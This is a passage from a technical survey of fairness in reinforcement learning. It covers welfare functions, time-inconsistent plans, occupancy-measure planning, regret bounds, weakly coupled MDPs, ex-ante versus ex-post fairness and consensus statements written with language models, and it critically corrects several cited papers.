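or with the nearest probability between 0 and 1. When γ is below ½, the errors shrink. At γ = 0.25, for example, the probabilities are 1, 0.33, 0.56, 0.48 and so on, and they approach ½. When γ is ½ or more, an algorithm that starts with a deterministic policy never settles. At γ = 0.9, even a start at 0.51 leads to 0.41, then 1, then 0.

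### The arm that nobody would explore

If we add a third arm that gives both agents ⅔, the fair policy always chooses it, because mixing the other two equally gives each agent only ½ per step on average. Neither agent would choose the new arm for itself, since each has a favourite arm that pays 1. A mixture of the agents' own best policies therefore never chooses the new arm, so it can't come close to the fair policy.

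Cousins and colleagues point out that exploration also suffers if the agents take turns controlling the learner, each using a standard algorithm to find out what is best for itself, because neither agent would explore the third arm properly. An agent can rule the arm out once it learns that the arm's reward is less than 1. The controller has to learn whether the reward is more than ½, because if it isn't, mixing the first two arms would be at least as good.

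The Bellman equation applies to a weighted sum of the values, but maximising such a sum does not solve the problem in general. Equal weights select the third arm, because its rewards add up to 4/3, while those of each other arm add up to 1. But with only the first two arms, maximising a weighted sum either means always choosing one arm or leaves every policy equally good, as in the two-job problem.

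### A head start

In the last of the three problems, the run begins in a state where agent 1 receives a reward of b whatever the controller does. The process then moves to the two-armed problem and stays there. If the controller chooses arm 1 with probability x, the values from the start are

V₁ = b + γx/(1 − γ) and V₂ = γ(1 − x)/(1 − γ).

Setting the two agents' values equal gives x = ½ − b(1 − γ)/(2γ). With γ = 0.9 and a head start of b = 3, the values are 3 + 9x and 9(1 − x), so x = ⅓ and both agents get 6.

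The formula gives a positive probability for arm 1 only if b is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 here. (Cousins and colleagues print this limit as γ/(γ − 1), which would be negative.) With a larger head start, the controller gives agent 2 every turn and still cannot equalise the values. If b = 12, the best achievable values are (12, 9).

Suppose b = 3 again, and the controller plans from scratch when it reaches the two-armed problem. It then faces the original problem without a head start, so it chooses each arm half the time.

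| Chance of arm 1 | Values from the start | Values from arrival at the two arms |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ (original plan) | (6, 6) | (3.33, 6.67) |
| ½ (new plan) | (7.5, 4.5) | (5, 5) |

Each plan is the best one available when the controller makes it. The controller abandons the original plan even though it has learned nothing new and its welfare function hasn't changed. Economists call such plans time-inconsistent. This never happens with a single reward, because the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state the plan reaches. In this problem, every welfare function that rewards transfers from richer to poorer agents leads to the same two plans as max-min fairness, because whatever one agent loses the other gains.

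One solution is for the controller to commit to its first plan. Siddique and colleagues proved that, for any given start, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The controller therefore has to store where the run started, but not what has happened since.

Cousins and colleagues are not satisfied with this solution either, because it gives the start too much weight as time goes on. Under the original plan, agent 2 gets two-thirds of the turns forever. After nine turns, each agent's undiscounted total averages 6. After a hundred, agent 1 averages about 36 and agent 2 about 67. If γ = 0.9 means that the run has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the expected totals are equal. If it only means that the controller cares less about later rewards, agent 2 eventually gets far more. Replanning at every step has the opposite fault, because it never makes up for agent 1's head start.

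The choice of when a run begins determines which advantages count. If a lender starts planning after one group has had years of easier credit, a policy that is fair from then on may leave that group's earlier advantage in place.

### Planning with occupancy measures

The remedy is to plan the whole run at once, by choosing an occupancy measure first and working out the policy afterwards. For discounted problems, Cousins and colleagues describe the following procedure:

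1. Treat the discounted occupancy measure d(s, a) as the unknown.
2. Require that no d(s, a) is negative, and that visits to each state match arrivals there: Σₐ d(s, a) = p(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′), where p(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum covers all s′ and a′.
3. Write each agent's value as Vᵢ = Σ d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a), and find the d that maximises the welfare of these values.
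4. Recover the policy by dividing: π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′).

In the head-start problem, the process visits the first state once. The discounted visits to the two-armed state add up to 9, which the controller splits into d₁ for arm 1 and d₂ for arm 2. The controller maximises the lower of 3 + d₁ and d₂, so d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 6. Dividing by 9 gives a probability of ⅓ for arm 1 and ⅔ for arm 2.

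The procedure works well if the welfare function is concave, which means that the welfare of an average of two lists of values is never lower than the average of their welfares. The sum, max-min, alpha-fairness and Gini welfare are all concave. The product of the agents' values is not, but its logarithm is, and maximizing either gives the same solution. With a concave welfare function, step 3 is a convex program, because the values are linear in d and the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. Any solution that no small change can improve is then the best one overall, so standard solvers can find it. Their running time grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and agents.

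The max-min problem is a linear program: maximise v subject to Vᵢ ≥ v for every agent. Gini welfare is harder to write out because its weights depend on how the agents rank. Doing so directly takes one constraint for every possible ordering of the agents, or about 3.6 million for ten agents. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent form that needs only N² constraints for N agents, or 100 for ten.

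The solution applies to only one starting point, so the controller has to solve the program again for another. The occupancy measure also doesn't determine the policy in states that the plan never visits, whereas the Bellman equation gives a best action in every state.

### Learning by optimism

When the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown, the controller must learn them as it acts. In Ju and colleagues' setting, it carries out K runs of H steps each and observes rewards only for the states it visits and the actions it takes. Its regret is the gap between the best possible welfare and the welfare of its policy in each run, summed over the K runs.

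Before each run, the controller estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the data it has so far. As in Satija and colleagues' algorithm, it then plans using the most favourable values within its margins of error, which encourages it to explore.

Optimism is simple for rewards. More reward never lowers welfare, so the controller adds the margin to every agent's estimated reward. Transition probabilities are harder because they add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. If both these probabilities and the occupancy measure were variables in the program, it would contain products of unknowns and no longer be convex.

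Ju and colleagues avoid this by using a single unknown, z(s, a, s′), which is the probability that the process is in s, the controller takes a, and the process then moves to s′. Suppose the estimated chance of moving to s′ after taking a in s is 0.6, with a margin of 0.1. Then z(s, a, s′) must be between 50% and 70% of the sum of z over all next states for the same s and a. This condition is linear, so the program stays convex. Dividing the entries of z gives the policy for the next run, much as before.

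With high probability, the regret is at most of order

C · H² · N · S · √(AK),

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with K. Here N, S and A are the numbers of agents, states and actions, and C depends on the welfare function. The average shortfall per run shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

After learning, the controller can draw one of its K policies at random for each new run. Since the welfare function is concave, the welfare of this mixture is at least the average welfare of the K policies, and can be much higher. In the two-armed problem, always choosing the same arm leaves one agent with nothing, but drawing one of these two policies with equal probability gives each agent an expected return of 5.

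### How the bound depends on alpha

The constant C is 1/N for max-min and ε^(−α) for alpha-fairness, where every agent is sure to get a return of at least ε. Alpha-fair welfare rises by V^(−α) per unit of return for an agent with value V, so it is steepest at V = ε.

Ju and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint, and again in the version published at ICLR 2024, that this constant decreases as α increases. This is true only if ε is above 1, which is possible in long runs because each step can give a reward of up to 1. If ε is below 1, the constant grows quickly as α increases. With ε = 0.1, it is 10 at α = 1, 100 at α = 2 and 100,000 at α = 5.

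This doesn't prove that fairer policies are harder to learn, because regrets for different values of α are not directly comparable. Changing α also changes the units in which alpha-fairness measures welfare. Max-min selects the same policy as alpha-fairness in the limit of large α, but it has one of the smallest constants because it measures welfare in ordinary units of return.

### One optimal policy, two measures of regret

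Mandal and Gan also plan optimistically. For max-min and Gini welfare, their regret is at most of order H²S√(AK), which matches Ju and colleagues' bound for max-min. For Nash welfare, their bound is

N · H^(N+1) · S · √(AK),

which grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than about N · (H/2)^N · √(SAK), which is exponential too. Yet Ju and colleagues' bound for proportional fairness, which selects exactly the same policy, grows only in proportion to N.

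Mandal and Gan measure regret on the product of the agents' values, while Ju and colleagues measure it on the sum of the logarithms of those values, so the two results don't conflict. Suppose the best policy gives every agent a value of 5, and the learner's policy gives every agent a value of 4. The table gives the regret from a single run.

| Number of agents | Shortfall in the product | Shortfall in the sum of logarithms |
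|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 8.7 million | 2.2 |

The learner makes the same mistake in both rows. The product can be as large as H¹⁰ because it multiplies ten values of up to H each.

Mandal and Gan's lower bound has the same cause. In the problems they use to prove it, every agent earns 1 per step in a good state and nothing in a bad one, and the learner has to find the action that makes the good state slightly more likely. Because the agents' rewards are identical, learning is no harder than with one agent. The lower bound grows only in proportion to N relative to the best possible product, which is about (H/2)^N.

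Unlike the product, the logarithm exaggerates losses to an agent whose value is already near zero. Suppose one agent has a value of 5, and the other's falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The product falls by only 0.045, but the sum of logarithms falls by 2.3. Regret on the product can therefore be low even when one agent gets almost nothing. The logarithm's sensitivity near zero is also why Ju and colleagues' bound includes 1/ε, while Mandal and Gan need no minimum return. Ju and colleagues say that the two bounds are not comparable.

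The difference in computing time matters more. Mandal and Gan's optimistic program has infinitely many unknowns, one for every plausible set of transition probabilities, while Ju and colleagues' program has finitely many. Mandal and Gan solve theirs indirectly in polynomial time for max-min and Nash welfare, but for Gini welfare the time grows as N^O(N), where N is the number of agents. If each agent chooses its own action from A options, there are A^N joint actions to learn about, and Mandal and Gan's bounds grow exponentially with N for every welfare function.

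For max-min, Mandal and Gan also consider a weaker kind of regret, which adds up each agent's values over all the runs and then takes the lowest total. The stronger kind takes the lowest value in each run and adds those up. A learner that switches between the two arms after each run does as badly as possible under the stronger kind but almost perfectly under the weaker one. The weaker kind makes sense if the same agents take part in every run and care about their totals.

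It also allows a simpler algorithm, a game between two learners. One maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, an ordinary single-reward problem. The other adjusts the weights after each run to favour agents who are behind. The algorithm's regret is at most of order HS√(AK), a factor of H less than before, as long as there are not too many agents compared with states and actions.

### Old records and large problems

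Sometimes the controller has only records of past decisions. Optimism is then dangerous because no new data will correct it. Ju and colleagues therefore subtract a margin from every estimated reward, and solve the same convex program with these pessimistic rewards and the estimated transition probabilities. The shortfall in welfare depends on how uncertain the data are along the path of the best policy, so poor data about states that this policy never visits do no harm.

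But the margin can be very large. It includes H times the uncertainty about transitions, so in a run of 20 steps, a total uncertainty of 0.05 lowers the reward by 1, the maximum reward for a single step. Ju and colleagues have to assume that every agent's value stays above ε after these deductions. With little data, this assumption may fail, and alpha-fair welfare may then be undefined.

For problems with too many states to list, they use policy gradients, which improve a neural network's policy in small steps. For proportional fairness, the direction of each step is

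∇ Σᵢ log Vᵢ = Σᵢ ∇Vᵢ / Vᵢ.

The gradient of Σᵢ log Vᵢ is the ordinary gradient for a weighted sum of rewards, with weights 1/Vᵢ that change as the policy changes. For other alpha-fair functions, the weights are Vᵢ^(−α).

The controller estimates both ∇Vᵢ and Vᵢ by averaging over a batch of runs. Ju and colleagues call the result unbiased, but the ratio of two averages generally isn't, so with small batches the policy can move in a slightly wrong direction on average. They also don't establish how quickly the method converges. They test only on randomly generated decision processes, which is enough to check the theory but doesn't show much about how well the methods would work in practice.

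### Judging policies instead of actions

Learning theorists often count a learner's mistakes, meaning actions that are clearly worse than the best one. This makes no sense in the head-start problem, because the fair policy chooses arm 1 a third of the time. No single choice of arm 1 is a mistake, although choosing it every time would be. The right probability also depends on where the run started.

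Cousins and colleagues therefore judge whole policies. At each step, their learner either takes an action to explore or outputs a policy for the current state. With high probability, it must explore only a limited number of times in total, and every policy it outputs must have welfare within ε of the best possible from that state. They call this model adversarial-fair KWIK, after the earlier "knows what it knows" framework, in which a learner may output "I don't know" but may not give a wrong answer.

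After the learner announces a policy, an adversary chooses the next state. This setup covers many ways of using the policy, such as following it for one step or a whole run, or restarting from another state. Cousins and colleagues let the system's user decide when to replan because no answer to the time-inconsistency problem seems right in every case. The adversary may also change the welfare function at every step, just as a society's idea of fairness may change.

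Their algorithm, E4, is an adaptation of E³, as Fair-E³ is. It sorts states into three sets:

- In an unknown state, it takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action often enough, the state becomes known.
- In a known state from which it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown one within T steps, it follows the policy most likely to get there.
- In any other known state, it solves the convex program with its estimates and announces the resulting policy.

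In the last case, E4 can safely output a policy because the process is unlikely to reach an unknown state within T steps, and discounting makes later rewards too small to matter. E4 also solves the problem of the compromise arm, since it tries every action equally often regardless of which agent prefers it. The data it collects are equally useful for any welfare function that meets the assumptions.

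The number of exploratory actions grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ), and logarithmically with the number of agents. It also depends on how steep the welfare function is. The proof covers max-min and Gini welfare, but not Nash welfare in its usual form as a geometric mean, because the geometric mean becomes infinitely steep as an agent's value approaches zero.

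Polynomial growth can still produce impractically large numbers. With γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1, max-min welfare and ε = 0.1, the formulas set T to 61 steps and require E4 to try each action in a state more than a billion times before the state counts as known.

E4 avoids Fair-E³'s exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ), partly because its exploratory actions don't have to be fair. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that exploration could harm some groups more than others and recommend monitoring it. They are also wary of starting from an existing policy, as Satija and colleagues' learner does, because that policy may already be biased.

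### Many agents who share a resource

The convex program has an unknown for every pair of state and action, and the number of states can be very large. If a company maintains 20 machines, each in one of three conditions, the whole system has 3^20 possible states, or about 3.5 billion.

Each machine wears out independently of the others, but they all share a budget for replacements. Problems like this can often be modelled as a weakly coupled Markov decision process, in which N small decision processes interact only through limits on shared resources. In Tu and colleagues' 2024 paper, each small process is an agent with its own return, and the controller maximises the Gini welfare of these returns.

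They prove that the problem becomes much easier if all the agents are alike. The agents must have the same states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and use resources in the same way. Swapping their names must also leave the probabilities of the starting conditions unchanged. At least one policy that maximises the sum of the agents' values then also maximises Gini welfare.

To see why, suppose the controller follows any given policy but shuffles the agents' names before the run starts. Since the agents are alike, this doesn't change the expected sum. But each agent is now equally likely to end up in each role, so they all have the same expected return, which is the average of the original ones. Gini welfare is at least as high for equal returns as for unequal ones with the same average. The highest possible Gini welfare is therefore the highest possible average, and a controller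 achieves it by reaching this average while treating the agents alike.

The argument works for any welfare function that is concave, keeps the same value when agents swap returns, and equals the common return when all agents have the same return. The power-mean form of alpha-fairness meets these conditions.

A policy can maximise the sum and still be unfair, even when the agents are alike. In the two-armed problem, every policy has the same sum, including the one that always serves agent 1. The policy must also be permutation-invariant, meaning that if two agents swap conditions, the controller swaps how it treats them. The theorem doesn't apply to the two jobs that earn 4 and 1 per turn, because they are not alike.

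Symmetry also shrinks the problem, because the controller can use the number of machines in each condition without tracking which ones they are. For 20 machines with three conditions, this reduces 3.5 billion states to 231. The number of states still grows quickly with more conditions, so Tu and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the share of machines in each condition and outputs how many of each to replace.

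They tested it on simulated machines with two different cost structures. The table gives Gini welfare for five machines.

| Method | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Network trained on two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Network trained on five machines | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
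| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

The Whittle index is a well-known rule for maximising the sum. It gives each machine a priority based on that machine's condition and replaces those with the highest priority. With quadratic costs, it comes within 0.3% of the best possible Gini welfare, although it isn't designed to be fair. With exponential costs, it falls 9% short. Replacing each machine in turn gives all of them an equal share of the budget, but does worse in both cases because it ignores how worn they are.

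*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) adds a platform with its own state and reward, such as a taxi company that sets prices and tells drivers where to go. The controller maximises the platform's expected return plus a multiple of the drivers' welfare. If the drivers are alike, and the platform's rewards and transitions don't depend on which driver does what, the controller can replace the drivers' welfare with their average return and look for a permutation-invariant policy.

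In a simulation based on New York taxi records, with 15 zones and 60 to 300 taxis, their method scored 19% to 26% higher on this objective than one that also learned prices but assigned taxis by looking only one step ahead. Its lead was larger over a rule that gave each ride to the available driver with the lowest income so far. With 60 taxis, for example, their method scored 421 and the rule scored 260. However, the rule used a high fixed price, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from how it chose drivers.

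How rides are assigned to individual taxis also affects fairness. A policy that works with counts determines how many taxis in a zone should take a ride, but not which ones. Another test, in a network of four zones, compared choosing taxis at random with always choosing the lowest-numbered ones. Average income was similar, but Gini welfare was clearly lower when the same drivers always came first.

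With random choice and ten taxis, average income was 72.2 and Gini welfare was 70.6. In theory the two should be equal, so the small gap probably comes from estimating each driver's expected income from a limited number of runs. Drivers with equal expected incomes can still earn different amounts on any particular day.

The theorem identifies cases where fairness does not lower the average return, all of which involve agents that are equally easy to help. Tu and colleagues leave populations of unlike agents for future work, and suggest dividing them into types. Shuffling names within each type would equalise its members' expected returns without changing their average, so the controller would only have to balance one value per type. With two types of driver, it would still face a choice like the one in the two-job example, and the answer would depend on the welfare function.

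## Fair in expectation, fair in each run, fair at each moment

Suppose a controller tosses a coin at the start of each run and gives a prize worth 1 to agent 1 on heads or to agent 2 on tails. In every run, one of the agents gets nothing, but each has an expected return of ½, the same as under a policy that always gives each of them ½.

### Two ways to average

Let G be the list of the agents' returns in one run, and W a welfare function. The controller can average the returns over chance and then apply W, or apply W to each run and then average the results:

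- welfare of expected returns: W(E[G])
- expected welfare: E[W(G)]

Value-based fairness, as defined so far, measures the welfare of agents' expected returns, which economists call the ex-ante approach. The ex-post approach computes welfare from the realized returns in each run and then takes the expectation. The table compares the two approaches for max-min fairness.

| Policy | Returns | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
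|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour agent 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the prize | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | ½ | 0 |
| Toss one coin for both agents | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| Give both a little less than ½ | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Expected welfare equals the welfare of expected returns when welfare is the sum of returns. For any other concave welfare function, expected welfare can be lower but never higher, by Jensen's inequality.

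Expected welfare also depends on how we write the welfare function. The geometric mean of the returns and the sum of their logarithms are both called Nash welfare, and they rank fixed lists of returns in the same way. But suppose the controller can either give both agents a return of 2 for certain, or take a gamble that gives both agents 1 or both agents 3.5 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected geometric mean (2.25 versus 2), while the certain option has the higher expected sum of logarithms (1.39 versus 1.25).

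### The case for fairness in every run

Fan, Peng and colleagues, in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, agree. In their main example, a fleet of vehicles delivers limited supplies to several types of household, and each type should get the same proportion every time.

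The difference between fairness in expectation and fairness in each run matters less when the same agents take part many times. Kim and colleagues say that expected welfare suits a policy that will run once, and the welfare of expected returns suits one that will run many times while rewards accumulate. If two agents toss a coin for a prize a hundred times, the one who wins less often gets 46 prizes on average, close to an equal share. But if a hundred different pairs of patients each toss a coin once for a treatment, one patient in every pair goes without it.

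Maximizing expected welfare can lead the controller to reject a gamble that the agents would accept. In an example from Chouaki and colleagues, with numbers added here, the controller can give both agents 10 or take a gamble that leads to (0, 20) or (20, 2) with equal probability. The gamble's expected returns are (10, 11), so agent 2 does better on average and agent 1 does no worse. But if welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, the gamble's expected welfare is about 3.2, compared with 10 for the certain option. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that expected returns are the wrong basis for judging efficiency here, and they prefer to compare how likely each policy is to reach each level of return.

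An agent might complain that the controller is protecting people from a risk they are willing to take. A defender of expected welfare can reply that the agents accept the gamble only because neither knows who will lose, whereas the controller already knows that one of them will end up with 2 or less.

Maximising expected welfare still doesn't guarantee that every run is fair. For example, the expected lowest return is 0.4 if both agents always get 0.4, but it is also 0.4 if they get (0.5, 0.5) in 80% of runs and (1, 0) in the rest. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of where to place a facility to minimise the highest cost to any one person.

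### The case for fair chances

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that the controller should maximise the welfare of expected returns rather than expected welfare. Its reason is that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment because the welfare function is non-linear. This argument is incomplete, since both approaches use the same non-linear function.

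The economist Peter Diamond made a stronger argument in 1967, when he objected to Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to the first patient, because one patient lives and one dies either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

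His objection applies to every impartial welfare function if the controller maximises expected welfare. Since W(1, 0) = W(0, 1), always choosing the same patient yields the same expected welfare as tossing a coin. Max-min fairness and Nash welfare rank the coin toss higher only when the controller applies them to expected returns.

Philosophers disagree about why a lottery would be fair. John Broome argues that people with equal claims should have them satisfied equally, and that an equal chance is a partial substitute when the good cannot be divided. Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that a further lottery is unnecessary, because the "great lottery" of birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being in either position. This reply is unconvincing if the hospital's rule always favours patients from one family. Patients from other families may have had an equal chance of being born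 into that one, but the hospital itself has still given them no chance.

Giving people fair chances creates a problem once the outcome is known. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the loser points out that their mother still prefers a coin toss to giving the winner the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she looks only at the future, she should agree, and she'll face the same request after every toss. To avoid this, she has to take into account the chance the loser already had. This is time inconsistency, as in the head-start problem, and the controller can again avoid it by committing to its first plan.

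Neither approach avoids such problems because, by Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum can both respect everyone's preferences between gambles and rank gambles by the expected value of their outcomes. The welfare of expected returns respects those preferences, but it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. Maximising expected welfare ranks gambles by the expected value of their outcomes, but it can go against everyone's preferences, as when the controller rejects the gamble with expected returns of (10, 11).

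A policy can sometimes do well by both standards. In the two-armed problem, each turn gives a reward of 1 to one of two agents, and γ = 0.9. If the controller tosses a coin at every turn, each agent's expected return is 5, but whichever agent does worse in a run gets only about 4.1 on average. If the agents alternate instead, the one who starts gets 5.26 and the other gets 4.74. Tossing a coin once to decide who starts makes both expected returns exactly 5, while the returns in every run are still 5.26 and 4.74.

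Fair division researchers call this goal "best of both worlds", which *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* describes as combining exact fairness in expectation with an approximate guarantee for every outcome. Fairness in expectation is often easy to achieve on its own. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) shows that when goods arrive one at a time, giving each to a random recipient is enough. Randomising doesn't improve guarantees that must hold in every outcome, because if a randomised method always meets such a guarantee against goods fixed in advance, some deterministic method meets it too.

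### What the controller has to remember

Maximising expected welfare can be much harder than maximising the welfare of expected returns, which the controller can do by solving a convex program. Fan and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare by encoding the division of indivisible goods as a reinforcement learning problem. Each state is an item, each action gives the item to one user, and the reward is the item's value to that user. Finding the best policy is then the same as finding the best division, which is APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution arbitrarily close to the optimum.

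This hardness result doesn't apply to the welfare of expected returns, because assigning items at random makes them divisible in expectation. A 50% chance of an item adds as much to a user's expected return as half the item would. With three identical items and two users, random assignment can give each user 1.5 items in expectation, but any actual assignment gives one of them at least two.

A controller may also need memory to be fair in each run, even when it can be fair in expectation without it. In another example by Fan and colleagues, chance first gives a reward of 1 to one of n users. The process then moves to a state that is the same whoever received the reward, and the controller must give 1 to everybody except one user of its choice. A controller that remembers the first recipient leaves that user out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is always 1. Without memory,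 the controller leaves out the first recipient in one of n runs on average. In all other runs somebody gets nothing, so the expected geometric mean is 1/n. But if the controller without memory picks the user at random, everyone's expected return is 1, so the geometric mean of the expected returns is 1, the same as with memory.

The controller can get the Bellman equation back by adding the returns so far, R, to the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* defines the reward in this enlarged problem as the change in welfare at each step:

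W(R + r(s, a)) − W(R).

Over a run, these changes add up to the welfare of the final returns minus the welfare of zero returns. An ordinary planning algorithm that maximises the expected sum of the changes therefore maximises expected welfare. The drawback is that it needs many more states. If ten agents can each have collected between 0 and 20 units, every original state becomes about 17 trillion states.

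This enlarged problem is equivalent to optimizing expected welfare, and under that objective the best policy for a fixed state generally depends on past rewards. The same paper mistakenly attributes both properties to its own objective, the welfare of expected returns. In the paper's example, a controller with one more unit to give should give it to agent 2 if the returns so far are (10, 2), and to agent 1 if they are (2, 10).

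Suppose these two histories are equally likely, and the controller uses Gini welfare with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

| Who gets the last unit | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent who is behind | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| A random agent | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.1 |

Memory raises only expected welfare, because from a fixed start a policy without memory can maximise the welfare of expected returns, although it may have to randomise and, in a run of fixed length, to know the step number. The paper's experiments average the returns over runs before applying the welfare function, so they measure the welfare of expected returns, whereas its method trains policies to improve expected welfare.

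*Fair Prophets* (2026) finds a similar contrast when a decision-maker divides a budget among agents whose values become known one at a time. The decision-maker only has to balance the agents' expected gains when the objective is the welfare of expected returns, but when the objective is expected welfare, the amount of budget left when later values appear also matters.

### Learning with a running total

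Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adapts a standard method that learns action values from experience. For each state and action, it stores a list Q(s, a) of estimated future returns, one per user. It usually chooses the action with the highest

W(R + γᵗ Q(s, a)),

where R is the discounted return so far and t the number of steps taken. Users who are behind therefore get priority. When the algorithm updates its estimates, however, it assumes that later choices will depend only on the state, so Q doesn't reflect the policy it actually follows.

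The algorithm also averages future returns over chance before it applies the welfare function. Suppose one action gives both users 0.4, and another leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, the algorithm estimates the second action's return as (0.5, 0.5) and chooses it. The expected geometric mean is then 0 instead of 0.4. Fan and colleagues use almost the same numbers to argue for expected welfare, but in their example the randomness comes from the policy, so the algorithm can avoid it.

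They present a proof that the estimates converge, but acknowledge that the result may not be optimal. The proof relies on the claim that each update brings any two tables of estimates closer together. This is true with a single reward but not with several, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch the preferred action from one that favours user 1 to one that favours user 2. In the two-armed problem with γ = 0.9, repeating the exact update eventually makes the estimated returns of the preferred action alternate forever between (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26). With a small learning rate, the estimates may still hover around a balance, so the method can work in practice.

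The experiments simulated a taxi serving several routes and an agent collecting gold, gems and swords on a grid. Welfare Q-learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both. Maximising a weighted sum of rewards earned the most in total in the taxi simulation, but neglected the harder routes whatever the weights. A rule that moved to the next route every 227 steps came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi simulation, but not in the other. Fan and colleagues didn't test a policy that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns, so the experiments don't show how much it matters whether one averages before or after computing Nash welfare.

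### A lottery that no group can block

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies both approaches to writing a statement that reflects the opinions of everyone in a group. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A language model prompted with a person's written opinion stands in for that person. The person's return from a statement is the probability that this model would write it.

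Blair and Larson first look for a lottery over complete statements that is in the ex-ante core, meaning that no coalition can block it. A coalition of k out of N people controls k/N of the probability. It blocks a lottery if it could use that share to give every member at least as high an expected return as the lottery does, and at least one member a higher one.

Suppose two of three people want statement X and the third wants Y, and each person gets a return of 1 if their statement is chosen and 0 otherwise. A controller that maximises the sum of returns always chooses X, so the third person gets 0. That person can block this, because putting their own third of the probability on Y would give them an expected return of ⅓. A controller that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns chooses X with probability ⅔ and Y with probability ⅓, which nobody can block.

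This is true in general, because of the inequality behind Nash welfare's guarantee to each agent. If we divide each agent's return under any other lottery by its return under the Nash lottery, the ratios add up to at most N. If k agents could block the Nash lottery, some other lottery would give each of them a ratio of at least N/k, and one of them a larger ratio, so the total would exceed N, contradicting the inequality.

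Blair and Larson find the lottery by listing every possible statement and solving a convex program. They then calculate the probability of each next token from the lottery. In a test with 81 possible statements, no coalition could block the Nash lottery, however polarised the simulated people were. Always choosing the statement with the highest total return and choosing one at random both became much easier to block as polarisation grew.

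Listing all statements is impossible for longer texts, since choosing between two tokens at each of 50 steps gives about 10¹⁵ statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of text instead, but this excludes some statements, and the guarantee then covers only the rest. They prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the excluded statements are the ones everybody likes.

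A group that needs a consensus usually publishes only one statement, and in the example above there is a one-in-three chance that two of the three people will get a statement they don't want. For a single statement, Blair and Larson therefore switch to max-min fairness and search for a text that suits the least satisfied person. They measure this by perplexity, which is lower when a person's model gives the text a higher probability. Across three topics, the highest perplexity among the people averaged 2.9 with their best search method and 6.4 when they picked the best of four ordinary drafts. The test favours their method because the search uses the same measure that scores the result.

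The models are also imperfect substitutes for people. Among 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements, the models' probabilities correlated positively but fairly weakly with the ratings. The correlation rose when the model saw more of what the person had written.

### When the rewards arrive

Even if every run ends with equal totals, some agents may have waited much longer than others. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B. In the first, A gets 20,000 a month for two months, and then B does. In the second, A and B each get 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan people in B go unprotected for the first two months.

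They define four standards for judging a run:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end of the run.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness looks after every step.
- Bounded fairness looks at moments that meet some condition, for instance after every million doses.

At each of these moments, a "status" records how well each party has done so far, such as the number of doses it has received. Another function combines the results into one score. The table applies max-min fairness to the vaccine plans, in thousands of doses.

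| Score | A first, then B | Equal shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Lower total at the end | 40 | 40 |
| Lower total every two months, added up | 40 | 60 |
| Lower total every month, added up | 60 | 100 |
| Lower total in the worst month | 0 | 10 |

The status is a running total, so the controller can make up for past unfairness later, which Deng and colleagues' stepwise constraint does not allow.

Reducing each month to a single number hides which country was behind. Suppose the countries repeat the first plan over another four months, but with B going first. B trails for the first three months, and A trails by the same amounts in months five to seven. The lowest monthly totals don't show that these deficits balance. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider adding up each party's lead or deficit over time before combining the totals across parties. By this measure, the eight-month plan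 is perfectly fair, but it would not be if A went first both times.

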